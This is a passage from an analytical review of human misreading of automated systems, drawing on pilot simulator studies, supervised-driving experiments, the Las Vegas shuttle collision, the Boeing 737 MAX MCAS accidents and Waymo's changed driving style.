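Before take-off, researchers asked 20 pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the automatic throttle is still pushing the engines towards take-off power. If the pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, it will push them forward again. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it. Three of them remembered when the researchers asked directly, and two others said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. Four pilots gave the right answer straight away, though one did not know why it was right.

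Only five pilots could predict both of the main mode indications that appear during the take-off run. Later the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display where the guidance symbols had disappeared.

The researchers told the pilots in this study that speed was unimportant, so the results show what pilots expected of the automation but provide little evidence about the effect of time pressure. They suggest that many pilots would begin a real aborted take-off with a wrong belief about the throttle and would have only seconds to correct it. Some would probably manage, since a pilot who feels the levers moving forward may hold them back without knowing why they moved.

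Some of the pilots had been unaware of these gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Routine flights had seldom exposed these gaps, and fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks.

Experienced pilots partly protected themselves by using simpler modes when time was short. When asked to pick up a radio course soon after take-off, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used a panel of knobs and buttons, while five of the six newcomers programmed the computer. At high altitude, when they had time to spare, most of the experienced pilots programmed the computer too. The simpler modes mostly do only what the pilot has just asked for, which leaves less to misread. Woods and Sarter add that trouble in flight gives a crew more information to process, so a system that takes effort to interpret requires the most attention when the crew is already busiest.

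### Poor monitoring or a wrong picture of the system

Researchers disagree about why pilots miss signs of what the automation is doing. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that people who trust a reliable system too much become complacent, check it less and lose track of its actions. On this view, the problem is mainly how an individual monitors the machine.

Rankin, Woltjer and Field treat surprise as part of sensemaking, in which people continuously try to fit what they see into a "frame", their current understanding of the situation. A pilot may look at the right instrument but interpret it using the wrong frame, until something fits so badly that the frame has to change. The displays and the automation shape the frame as much as the pilot does, so a surprise is a failure of the whole human-machine system. In the Bayesian account, changing the frame would mean adding an explanation the pilot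 had not considered.

If poor monitoring is to blame, airlines should train pilots to check more, but if the frame is wrong, they should help pilots understand the system and give them practice with ambiguous situations.

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) compared the two models using a survey of airline pilots in the Netherlands. Of the 200 pilots who returned the questionnaire, 180 described their most recent automation surprise. De Boer and Dekker derived a different prediction from each model for three of the questions.

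| Question | Poor monitoring predicts | Sensemaking predicts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did your trust in the system fall? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% no change, 9% a large fall |
| Who or what discovered the surprise? | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | 89% the pilot, 7% an alert, 5% a colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor awareness | Lack of knowledge about the system | 63% named a malfunction, 24% wrong input, 19% lack of knowledge |

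They conclude that all three results favour sensemaking, but each is weaker than it looks.

How much trust people report depends on when they are asked. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people use a self-driving car in a simulator and rate their trust eight times during each 15-minute drive. In the last drive, the car twice swerved towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by roughly a third after a failure, but it recovered fully by the end of the drive when the failures came early. Pilots in the Dutch survey were recalling events that might have happened months earlier, so their trust could have dropped sharply and recovered long before they answered.

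The 89 per cent figure partly reflects the question itself, because pilots can report only the surprises they know about, and an alert that sounds early enough may prevent a surprise.

The ranking of causes depends on how they are counted. The pilots named 315 causes for their 180 surprises, and De Boer and Dekker report that 38 of these causes, or 12 per cent, were too much trust. The 63 per cent for malfunctions, however, must be a share of the 180 surprises, because 63 per cent of 315 is more than 180. Counted the same way, too much trust played a part in 21 per cent of the surprises. If the 19 per cent for lack of knowledge is also a share of surprises, pilots named too much trust slightly more often. In answer to a separate question about surprises in general, they put lack of knowledge ahead, but only by 3.1 to 2.9 on a six-point scale.

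Most pilots blamed a malfunction, which neither model had predicted. De Boer and Dekker argue that certified aircraft systems rarely fail, so most of these pilots must have misunderstood a system that was working correctly. If they are right, the most common misreading in the survey was mistaking intended behavior for a fault. But nobody checked what each system had been set to do, and real faults do happen, such as the false sensor readings before both Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

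The survey therefore gives the sensemaking model only modest support. Sarter and Woods's simulator study supports it better, because its pilots often could not predict the system even when asked directly and given time to think. Checking a display more often won't help a pilot who does not know what its letters imply.

The Dutch survey is more informative about how often surprises happen and how much harm they do. It estimated about three surprises per pilot per year. Nine in ten did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one surprise led to damage.

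### Drivers who saw the obstacle

Drivers usually have much less time than pilots to recover from a surprise. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car that appeared to drive itself. For 76 of them, the drive ended with an obstacle that the car would not avoid. Twenty-one of the 76 (28 per cent) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it.

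Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the recordings of those 76 drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Each driver had followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with a test leader and a safety driver in the back seat. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing either a rubbish bag or a stationary balloon car. The driver's own car did not brake or give a warning.

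The researchers had told the drivers that they must supervise the car throughout and that it could not handle some situations, including objects in the lane. Sixty of the 76 had learned this in a classroom session. During the drive, anyone who looked away too often or for too long received a reminder, and 30 of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

The drivers first glimpsed the obstacle from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then hid it until they were about three seconds away. All but one of the drivers were looking at the road during the last two seconds, yet about a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Ninety-five per cent of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, in which the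 driver sees the hazard but wrongly expects the automation to deal with it.

A driver who sees a rubbish bag in the lane knows that it must be dealt with, but cannot tell from the bag whether the car will respond. The best evidence is whether the car starts to brake, and that comes late.

A rough calculation shows how late. At 70 kilometres an hour the car covers 19.4 metres every second. If it can slow by 8 metres per second every second, which is a hard emergency stop, it needs

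$$\frac{19.4^2}{2\times 8}\approx 24\text{ metres}$$

to stop. It can therefore keep its speed until 1.2 seconds before the obstacle and still stop in time. Until then, a car that is going to brake and a car that isn't behave in exactly the same way. In Bayesian terms the likelihood ratio is 1, so the driver's expectation stays where it started however hard she stares at the bag. If she expects a gentler stop of 5 metres per second every second, the car should start braking 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, and she can notice that something is wrong a little sooner.

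Every driver who avoided the obstacle had begun to steer by about one second before reaching it. A driver who waited to see whether the car would brake therefore had between 0.2 and 0.9 seconds to notice that it had not and start steering. The obstacle had been visible for longer than that, but drivers could not tell any earlier whether the car would brake for it.

The drivers' timing fits this explanation. After the event, Pipkorn and colleagues compared the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle with the 26 who reported low trust. Both groups first showed surprise at about the same time, 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before the obstacle. But the low-trust drivers began to steer 1.9 seconds before it and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before it. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group. (These times are medians.)

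Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to, and the two groups that had received the same training steered at similar times. This suggests that delay in getting hands to the wheel was not the main problem.

Poor monitoring probably still played a part. About 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had spent relatively little of the previous half hour looking at the road ahead. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed also tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, although this difference was not significant by the researchers' strict standard. A driver who has been looking elsewhere may know less about how the car behaves, or may need longer to work out what is happening.

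Some of the 76 might have crashed even if they had been driving themselves, but the number is unknown because there was no comparison group in manual control. Like the volunteers in the smoke experiment, some may also have trusted the researchers to keep them safe, and so waited longer than they would on a public road.

### False emergency braking

Victor and colleagues' drivers wrongly expected their car to brake. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) examines a car that braked when it should not have. Its 32 participants used a realistic simulator in which the car controlled its own steering and speed. When a vehicle ahead moved into a turning lane, the emergency braking system wrongly detected it as an obstacle. The car braked hard with a lorry behind it, while a collision warning appeared in front of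 the driver and a tone sounded.

Drivers could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator, and seven of the 32 did so before the car stopped.

| What the driver did | Number of drivers |
|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator | 7 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 7 |
| Made no visible foot movement | 9 |

Lack of time does not seem to explain most of the failures. The seven drivers who succeeded took an average of 0.8 seconds to move their foot and another 1.1 seconds to press the pedal. If the car was travelling at its target speed of 100 kilometres an hour and decelerating at 5 metres per second squared, it took between five and six seconds to stop. The lorry might have reached the car sooner, but many drivers still had time to press the accelerator.

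A driver who believed the warning would have had good reason to leave the brake alone or to press it harder. Such a driver would have mistaken a fault for intentional braking, and the car's signals would have made that mistake more likely. Another driver might have realised that the braking was false without knowing how to stop it. The nine who rested a foot on the accelerator may have known what to do but been afraid to speed up during a collision warning. Recordings of the drivers' feet are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

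Before the drive, the 16 participants with experience of driver-assistance systems read a sheet, based on manufacturers' manuals, that explained how to override the brake. They did not respond significantly differently from the others. Paula and colleagues suggest that people cannot recall such instructions in a sudden emergency. However, only the experienced drivers received the sheet, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of experience. Experience might have made those drivers trust the brake more, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the instructions.

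The same people did much better with another failure in the same simulator. On a bend, the car did not turn sharply enough and drifted into the oncoming lane as another vehicle approached. All 31 drivers who had the automation switched on crossed the centre line and then steered back. On average they took 0.37 seconds to begin moving their hands, 0.44 seconds to bring them to the wheel and start steering, and 0.65 seconds to reach the full turn of the wheel. They spent 1.9 seconds in the wrong lane.

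These drivers had presumably expected the car to hold its lane, so they too had misread it. But the mistake is obvious as soon as a car crosses the centre line, and drivers have years of practice at steering out of trouble. Most of the remaining delay came from moving their hands to the wheel and turning it, as 29 of the 31 had let go. Unexpected braking is more ambiguous, because a car should brake when there really is something ahead. Drivers also have almost no practice at accelerating out of trouble.

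Half the participants encountered the bend first and the other half encountered the false braking first, with no break between the two. Everyone had therefore seen the car fail once before the second problem, which gave them more reason to be suspicious than drivers on an ordinary journey would have.

### Cars with more than one level of automation

A driver can also misread a car that is working correctly if she mistakes which mode it is in. SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, divides driving automation into levels. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may do something else until it signals her to take over. Some cars offer both, so looking away can become dangerous when the car switches from Level 3 to Level 2 during a drive.

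Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, studied 16 people driving a car with Level 2 and Level 3 automation on a busy road near Gothenburg. The Level 2 system was real, but a hidden driver in the back seat simulated the Level 3 system. The researchers explained both systems beforehand, asked participants to think aloud as they drove, and interviewed them afterwards.

Eight of the 16 drivers showed mode confusion, in 25 cases altogether. Some treated Level 2 as a hands-free system and let go of the wheel. Others kept holding the wheel and watching the road when Level 3 was in control. "I'm trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems," said one participant who was switching between them.

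Letting go of the wheel in Level 2 is the more dangerous mistake, because nobody may be ready if the car reaches its limits. Being too cautious in Level 3 can also cause problems. Two drivers who were already holding the wheel thought a request to take over meant their hands were in the wrong place, so they shifted their grip and did not press the buttons that would have given them control.

Each driver used two displays, one of which the researchers had redesigned to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. There were 10 cases of confusion with the older display and 15 with the redesigned one. The difference means little, because the study had so few participants and was not designed to compare the displays, but there is no sign that the redesign helped.

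Novakazi and colleagues attribute 24 of the 25 cases to misunderstandings about what each system was for. A driver who let go of the wheel in Level 2 complained that it was not clear "when it wants to help me". The driver was taking the intentional stance, describing the system as if it had wants, which gave them no way to tell the two systems apart.

Five of the participants also made 37 other errors, such as trying to switch on Level 3 where it was not available. They often based their expectations on their own cars or on what they had read. One driver wanted to use Level 3 in the city because of articles about automated cars, although the researchers had explained that it worked only on certain main roads. In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, too, prior expectations persisted despite explicit instructions.

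Some of the 25 cases may have been caution rather than confusion. Several participants believed that the law made them responsible whatever the car was doing, and a person who keeps watching the road for that reason may know that Level 3 is on. The study also included no planned emergencies, so it shows how people come to be wrong about the mode, but not how long they would take to correct the mistake with an obstacle ahead.

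### Telling misreading from slow reaction and overtrust

A car can hit a rubbish bag because its driver overtrusts it, misreads it or reacts too slowly. She overtrusts the car if, before anything happens, she believes it can handle more than it can. She misreads it if, as it approaches the bag, she wrongly believes it is about to brake. She reacts too slowly if she knows it will not brake but takes too long to steer.

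Overtrust often leads to misreading, but people can misread a machine without trusting it too much. A driver who relies on a car that brakes for 999 obstacles out of 1,000 will still wrongly expect it to brake for the remaining one. An earlier sign that the car will not brake would help her more than training her to trust it less.

Overtrust is hard to separate from misreading in the test-track experiments. Pipkorn and colleagues asked drivers, after they had hit or missed the obstacle, to rate how far they had trusted the automation to handle it. This is close to asking whether they had expected the car to avoid it. Drivers who had just crashed may also have reported trusting the car because it was a convenient explanation.

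Ratings taken before the event avoid this problem. Because Ebinger and colleagues asked about trust throughout each drive, they could compare it before and after a failure. They also tracked drivers' eyes and found that drivers watched the road more after the car had swerved and less once it was driving normally again. But a trust rating doesn't measure what the driver expects the car to do in the next few seconds. Asking for one every couple of minutes may also make drivers more wary.

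Researchers can detect misreadings most directly by asking people to predict what a machine will do before the outcome is known. Sarter and Woods did this when they asked pilots which mode indications would appear next. Wrong answers could not be excuses made up afterwards or the result of slow physical reactions. However, the pilots had plenty of time to answer, so the method has not yet shown what people believe in the last seconds of an emergency.

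Pipkorn and colleagues describe a study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues that compared how quickly drivers responded when the vehicle ahead braked. Some drivers were using adaptive cruise control, which normally slows the car for traffic but had silently failed. Others were using ordinary cruise control, which does not respond to traffic. The drivers using adaptive cruise control took longer to brake. Both groups had to move a foot to the same pedal, so the difference probably came from what they expected the car to do, although the adaptive cruise control group may also have been paying less attention.

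Varying the time available can also help show whether drivers crash because they react slowly or because they are waiting for the car to brake. If they are slow, an extra second should prevent many crashes. If they are waiting for the car to brake, seeing the obstacle a second earlier should help little, because they still can't see any sooner that the car is failing to brake. Pipkorn and colleagues reported something close to this comparison. Drivers showed surprise about two seconds earlier when the obstacle was a stationary car than when it was a rubbish bag (8.5 seconds away, compared with 6.5). Yet they did not steer significantly earlier, and the crash rates were almost the same (8 of 30 for the car and 13 of 46 for the bag).

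That result counts against slow reaction as the explanation, but one person judged the moment of surprise from video, and the car in front again hid both obstacles until the last three seconds. A better experiment would vary when the car in front pulls out. It would also stop some simulator runs a second or two before the obstacle and ask drivers what their own car is about to do.

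## Accident investigations and crash records

Accident investigators cannot ask people just before a crash what they expect the machine to do, so they have to infer it afterward from recordings, damage and interviews. However, they can study people who were in real danger, with no researcher to keep them safe.

### The shuttle that stopped three metres away

On 8 November 2017, a truck reversed into a driverless shuttle in downtown Las Vegas on the shuttle's first day of carrying passengers there. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019).

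The truck driver was backing into an alley to make a delivery. He saw the shuttle turn into the street and knew it was automated because he had seen it on test runs. The shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres, began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about 3 metres away, the distance its maker, Navya, had programmed it to keep from any obstacle. An attendant on board pressed the emergency stop button as a precaution, but by then the shuttle was barely moving.

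The truck kept reversing. The passengers and the attendant waved, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit it. Nobody was hurt.

The driver told investigators he had glanced right while reversing, seen the shuttle halfway down the street, and assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. He then looked left, waited for a pedestrian to clear the alley, and turned back to the right as the truck hit the shuttle. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver backing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away for him to finish. It added that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control because the hand-held controller was in a storage compartment.

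The driver was right that the shuttle would stop, but wrong about where. In the terms used here, he predicted the wrong next action.

He was not short of time. If the truck covered about 3 metres in 11 seconds, it was moving at roughly 1 kilometre an hour. A driver can stop almost at once at that speed, so he had nearly all of those 11 seconds to react. He also said that he was not in a hurry. He spent the time watching parked cars and a pedestrian, which he had good reason to do. The accident is a case of divided attention combined with a strong expectation. The two probably reinforced each other, because a driver who is confident that a vehicle will keep its distance has little reason to check on it again.

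The NTSB did not say where the expectation came from. In *Can We Trust Autonomous Vehicles?*, a trucking magazine column, Park (2019) argues that the driver behaved as truck drivers always have, and that a human at the shuttle's controls might have reversed out of the way. This is plausible, since the driver had been delivering in downtown Las Vegas for at least 15 years. But nobody compared the shuttle's stopping distance of 3 metres from the truck with the distance human drivers leave when they stop behind or beside a reversing truck, and some of them must stop too close as well.

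It is also unclear whether the driver could have corrected his mistake by looking. He told investigators that the shuttle was on his blind side. But when they put the truck and a stand-in for the shuttle in roughly their crash positions, parts of the stand-in were visible through the truck's right-hand windows and mirrors, so a second look would probably have been enough.

On the day of the collision, city officials said the shuttle "did what it was supposed to do" (Fortune, 2017). The NTSB also found that it stopped as programmed. The accident happened because the driver expected the shuttle to behave differently from how it was programmed.

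### What the 737 MAX software was doing

Misreading an automated system had far worse consequences on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft flies at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle more like its predecessors. MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and it relied on one of the aircraft's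 two angle-of-attack sensors.

On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading. The final report of Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, explains the cycle that followed on the Lion Air flight:

1. MCAS tilts the stabiliser for up to about 10 seconds, by as much as 2.5 degrees.
2. The pilot feels the control column grow heavy, pulls back, and presses a thumb switch that trims the nose up again. Trimming means moving the stabiliser to take the load off the column.
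3. The thumb switch stops MCAS but also resets it.
4. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS starts again if the sensor still shows a high angle.

If the pilot undoes only part of each movement, the stabiliser ends up further nose-down after every cycle. Two full activations without correction were enough to move it to the limit of its travel.

MCAS was working as designed. It pushed the nose down whenever its sensor showed a high angle of attack, but the sensor reading was wrong. A pilot who knew this could have predicted each activation almost to the second. The Lion Air pilots could not have known, because neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS. Boeing had proposed leaving it out, reasoning that it would run in the background and that crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed.

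### Eleven minutes on Lion Air 610

The pilots were confused before MCAS did anything. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, the standard warning of a stall, and it kept shaking for most of the flight. Messages then appeared showing that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The first officer asked what the problem was and whether the captain wanted to return, but the captain did not answer. About a minute after take-off, the first officer told air traffic control that they had a "flight control problem". MCAS could not have caused that problem, because the flaps were not yet fully retracted.

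False stall warnings of this kind are extremely rare. KNKT cites Boeing's count of 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly due to sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one every 10 million hours. The captain had flown about 6,000 hours, so he had no chance to learn from experience what such a failure looks like.

When the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser for 10 seconds. The captain trimmed the nose up and asked for the flaps to be extended again, after which the aircraft became easier to control. Two minutes later the flaps were fully retracted again, and MCAS resumed. The cockpit voice recording contains no discussion of this second retraction.

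The crew could have explained what they saw in several ways, and none of the familiar explanations fitted well.

| Possible explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is about to stall | The captain's column is shaking | The speed is fairly high and the nose roughly level |
| The airspeed readings are wrong | The two sides disagree | Wrong readings alone would not make the column heavy |
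| The ordinary speed-trim software is adjusting the stabiliser | It often moves the stabiliser by itself | This movement is faster |
| The stabiliser is running away | The nose keeps being trimmed down | The movement stops when the pilot trims, then pauses |

The crew pursued the airspeed explanation. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed, and later asked for the written checklist. The first officer took nearly four minutes from the first request to find it and start reading. One step required the aircraft to be steady and in trim, which MCAS prevented. The checklist also treated a reading as unreliable only if it was off by more than 20 knots, and the captain's and first officer's airspeeds differed by only about 15.

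The pilots had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser that would have stopped MCAS, but nothing on the voice recording suggests that either of them considered that possibility. KNKT notes that a typical runaway is continuous. MCAS stopped whenever the captain trimmed and stayed inactive for the next five seconds, so each correction could have seemed to fix the problem. The noise of the shaking column may also have masked the sound of the trim wheel turning beside the pilots.

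A pilot who tried to diagnose the trim by experiment could have been misled too. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that pulling back on the column normally cuts off the trim motor if it is pushing the nose down. Boeing had disabled this cut-off while MCAS was active, so the same pull would stop one automatic system but not another. Because the pilots could not tell which system was moving the stabiliser, behaviour that was fully predictable to the designers would have seemed random to a pilot.

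The captain kept the aircraft under control for more than five minutes, then handed over to the first officer, who had been busy with the checklist and the radio. Adding up the durations in KNKT's timeline shows how differently the two men responded.

| Pilot flying | MCAS activations | Time MCAS trimmed nose-down | Time pilot trimmed nose-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain, after the flaps retracted again | 21 | about 96 s | about 122 s |
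| First officer, last minute | 4, and a fifth as the recording ended | about 23 s | about 10 s |

The first officer trimmed in the right direction, but far too little. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds (46 kilograms) of force and twice told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to air traffic control, replied that it was OK. The recording ended about 20 seconds later.

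The captain's corrections show that a pilot can counter a machine without understanding it. He corrected each movement well but never told the first officer that he had to trim against something every few seconds. The first officer therefore took over an aircraft that seemed to be in trim, with no warning that it would not stay that way.

Time pressure in the final minute does not fully explain the misreading, because the crew had about six minutes to observe repeated MCAS activations. The Bayesian account predicts that observing for longer will not lead people to an explanation they have never considered, and no explanation this crew had learned included MCAS.

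### The crew that recovered

The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the evening before as Lion Air flight 043, with a different crew and the same faulty sensor. The captain's column shook, the same messages appeared, and MCAS activated repeatedly. That crew eventually used two switches to disconnect the electric trim motor, trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, and landed safely.

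| | Flight 043 | Flight 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of earlier faults | An engineer briefed the crew | The voice recording contains no discussion of them |
| Pilots in the cockpit | Three, including one travelling as a passenger | Two |
| Comparing instruments | The captain handed over control, then compared them | The crew never completed the checklist |
| Recognising the trim problem | After 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations | Never |

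The third pilot warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was "too heavy to hold back". The captain switched off the electric trim, then switched it on again, and the nose started to go down almost at once. He then switched it off for good. This quick test was informative because the problem stopped when the trim was off and returned when it was on.

The captain never learned that MCAS existed, and he thought the airspeed fault was making the column shake. He only needed to know that the trim was moving by itself and that the switches would stop it. This suggests that people can sometimes escape the consequences of misreading a machine if they have a simple way to turn off the part causing the problem.

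KNKT thinks the briefing may have helped the crew of flight 043 identify the problem. The third pilot's warning and the captain's early handover probably helped too, but two flights are too few to show how much each factor mattered. The recovery was still slow, as three experienced pilots took nearly four minutes to recognise a fault that has a standard procedure.

### The three-second assumption

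Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond much faster. Following FAA guidance, it expected them to respond within three seconds to any change in flight condition, trim away the load on the control column, and follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure if the stabiliser kept moving.

The pilots met this standard if it is measured by their first movement. The captain of flight 610 pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, but he did not use the electric trim until MCAS had run for 10 seconds. On the second activation he took eight seconds. The captain of flight 043 responded in two to three seconds, then took more than three minutes to work out what was wrong. KNKT notes that the pilots were reacting to the growing force on the column, not to MCAS itself. People can react to a machine's action long before they understand the reason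 for it, so a single reaction time does not show how long understanding took.

Boeing's tests also made the problem easier to identify than it was in flight. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB describes how Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, to see how pilots coped. Boeing did not simulate the failed sensor, so the pilots faced only an unexpected trim movement, without a shaking column or conflicting speeds and altitudes. According to KNKT, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each one.

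The tests showed that pilots could control the aircraft when the trim moved, but not that they would recognise the trim as the problem while several other alarms distracted them. Boeing has since changed MCAS so that both sensors must agree, a false reading can trigger it only once, and the pilots can override it with the control column.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The Ethiopian Airlines crash is weaker evidence of misreading. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered an expanded runaway-stabiliser procedure that described the effects of a false sensor reading. The Ethiopian crew faced a shaking control column, conflicting instruments and a nine-second MCAS activation, and the captain only partly corrected the resulting trim. After the next activation, the pilots discussed the cut-out switches and then apparently used them, as the procedure required.

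By then the stabiliser was well out of position, so the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold the aircraft level. The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim about 32 seconds before impact. These could have worked only if the switches were back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft went into its final dive.

The crew seem to have identified the trim as the problem within a few activations. They may have restored electric power because they could no longer hold or trim the aircraft by hand, in which case the main difficulty was physical, or because they thought MCAS would not activate again. The NTSB, whose account relies on the preliminary report, does not say which.

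### Cars hit from behind

A count of rear-end collisions cannot show how many happened because a human driver misread a driverless car. Misreading is a plausible cause when the driverless car slows for something its software has detected and the driver behind sees no reason to stop. But human drivers also run into the back of each other, often because they are following too closely or looking at something else.

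A fair comparison would count how many times per mile driverless and human-driven cars are hit from behind on similar streets, using the same definition of a collision. Companies that run driverless cars tend to log minor bumps that human drivers never report, which can make their cars look more collision-prone than they are.

The best-known safety figures don't measure how often people misread autonomous cars. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. By then the fleet had driven 100 million miles without a driver. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer overall, but the figure combines every type of crash, and a low-speed bump from behind seldom injures anyone seriously. Drivers could hit Waymos from behind more or less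 often than they hit other cars without much effect on the total.

Simple mechanics show when misreading could matter. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed and brake equally hard. If the second driver starts braking $t$ seconds after the first, and the cars were $h$ seconds apart, they collide when

$$t > h$$

Suppose one driver expects the car ahead to stop and brakes after 0.8 seconds, while another expects it to continue and brakes after 1.5 seconds. Both stop in time with a two-second gap, and both crash with a half-second gap. The driver's expectation changes the outcome only when the gap is between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds. If the gap is shorter than that, it is enough to explain the crash.

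The circumstances of a crash can also suggest whether the driver misread the car. A driver who hits a car that has been waiting at a red light for five seconds has probably not misread it, because there is nothing left to predict. Misreading is more likely if the car stopped for no reason visible from behind. If misreading is an important cause of crashes, driverless cars should be hit more often than other cars when they stop for no visible reason, but about as often at red lights. If drivers hit them more often in both situations, the explanation may be where the cars drive or how companies report collisions.

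Frequent braking can also raise the number of collisions even when no driver misreads the car's intentions. A car that brakes twice as often gives inattentive drivers twice as many opportunities to hit it. Researchers therefore need to know how often the cars brake as well as how far they drive.

### When a software update changes the car

What people learn about how driverless cars behave can become out of date. Waymo's cars were known in San Francisco for being extremely cautious, and at a stop sign they would let the other driver go first. Bindley reported in December 2025 that they had begun to pull away faster, change lanes more readily and drive closer to other cars. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

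Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, was on a crossing when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. Surprised, he concluded, correctly, that Waymo had changed the programming. The car had waited until he was out of its path, but someone who expected it to stay still until they reached the kerb would have misread it.

A software update can change how a whole fleet drives within a short time without changing how the cars look, whereas human drivers don't all change their habits at once. Suppose a driver has met 100 Waymos at stop signs and 90 of them let her go first. After an update, only half do. If she gives every encounter equal weight, then after 20 more she will have seen 100 out of 120 give way, and will still put the chance at 83 per cent. After another 80 she will put it at 70 per cent. The long experience that made her predictions accurate before the update now makes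 her slower to correct them.

People may learn faster than this. Schreiber took one surprise as a sign that the rules had changed, rather than averaging it with everything he had seen before. But someone who lives outside the city or seldom meets a driverless car may keep expecting the old behaviour for a long time.

Bindley's article relies on accounts from residents, passengers and police officers, and does not measure whether the change has caused any collisions. The change might even prevent some, because a car that hesitates less surprises the driver behind it less often. Bindley reports accounts of Waymos rolling through stop signs, while Waymo says it designs them to stop completely. Without data from the car, it is hard to know whether an onlooker misjudged its speed or the car failed to stop as designed.

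### Hindsight and missing beliefs

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias is a particular danger when judging what someone should have understood about a machine. KNKT's timeline of flight 610 names MCAS repeatedly and gives the length of each activation in seconds. The crew had no such list and faced a shaking column, several messages, frequent radio calls and a force that came and went.

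Hindsight also affects what investigators look for. KNKT reviewed both pilots' training records and found remarks that seemed to foreshadow the accident. Instructors had noted that the first officer had difficulty with manual flying and that the captain needed to cooperate better with other crew members. These remarks may well be relevant, but KNKT did not compare them with the records of pilots who never crashed. That comparison would have made the evidence much stronger, because remarks that are common in pilots' files would explain little about this accident.

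The NTSB instead asked whether Boeing's assumptions about pilots were realistic. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that its report did not analyse what the accident pilots did, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. Hindsight is less of a problem with this approach because Boeing had written its assumptions down before the accidents, and investigators could compare them with what happened. The report therefore also contains little about what the pilots believed.

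It is hard to tell what a pilot believed, even from a complete recording. KNKT could not determine why the captain of flight 610 never mentioned the constant trimming. The voice recording would sound the same whether he had not realised how much he was trimming, had been too busy to speak, or had thought the first officer would notice for himself.

Researchers can sometimes infer what someone believed from what they did. Barshi and colleagues note that the captain agreed to retract the flaps, which reduces lift, and suggest that he had therefore decided the stall warning was false. That is reasonable, but he may instead have been following the usual routine after take-off without thinking about the warning. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot confirm his conclusion from the transcript.

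Survivors can describe what they believed, but their accounts also have weaknesses. The truck driver in the Las Vegas collision gave his account after police had cited him for improper backing, and a reasonable assumption about the shuttle would have been a better defence than a failure to look. His account is still credible because he also admitted that he had turned his attention elsewhere, but it cannot show how confident he was before the crash.

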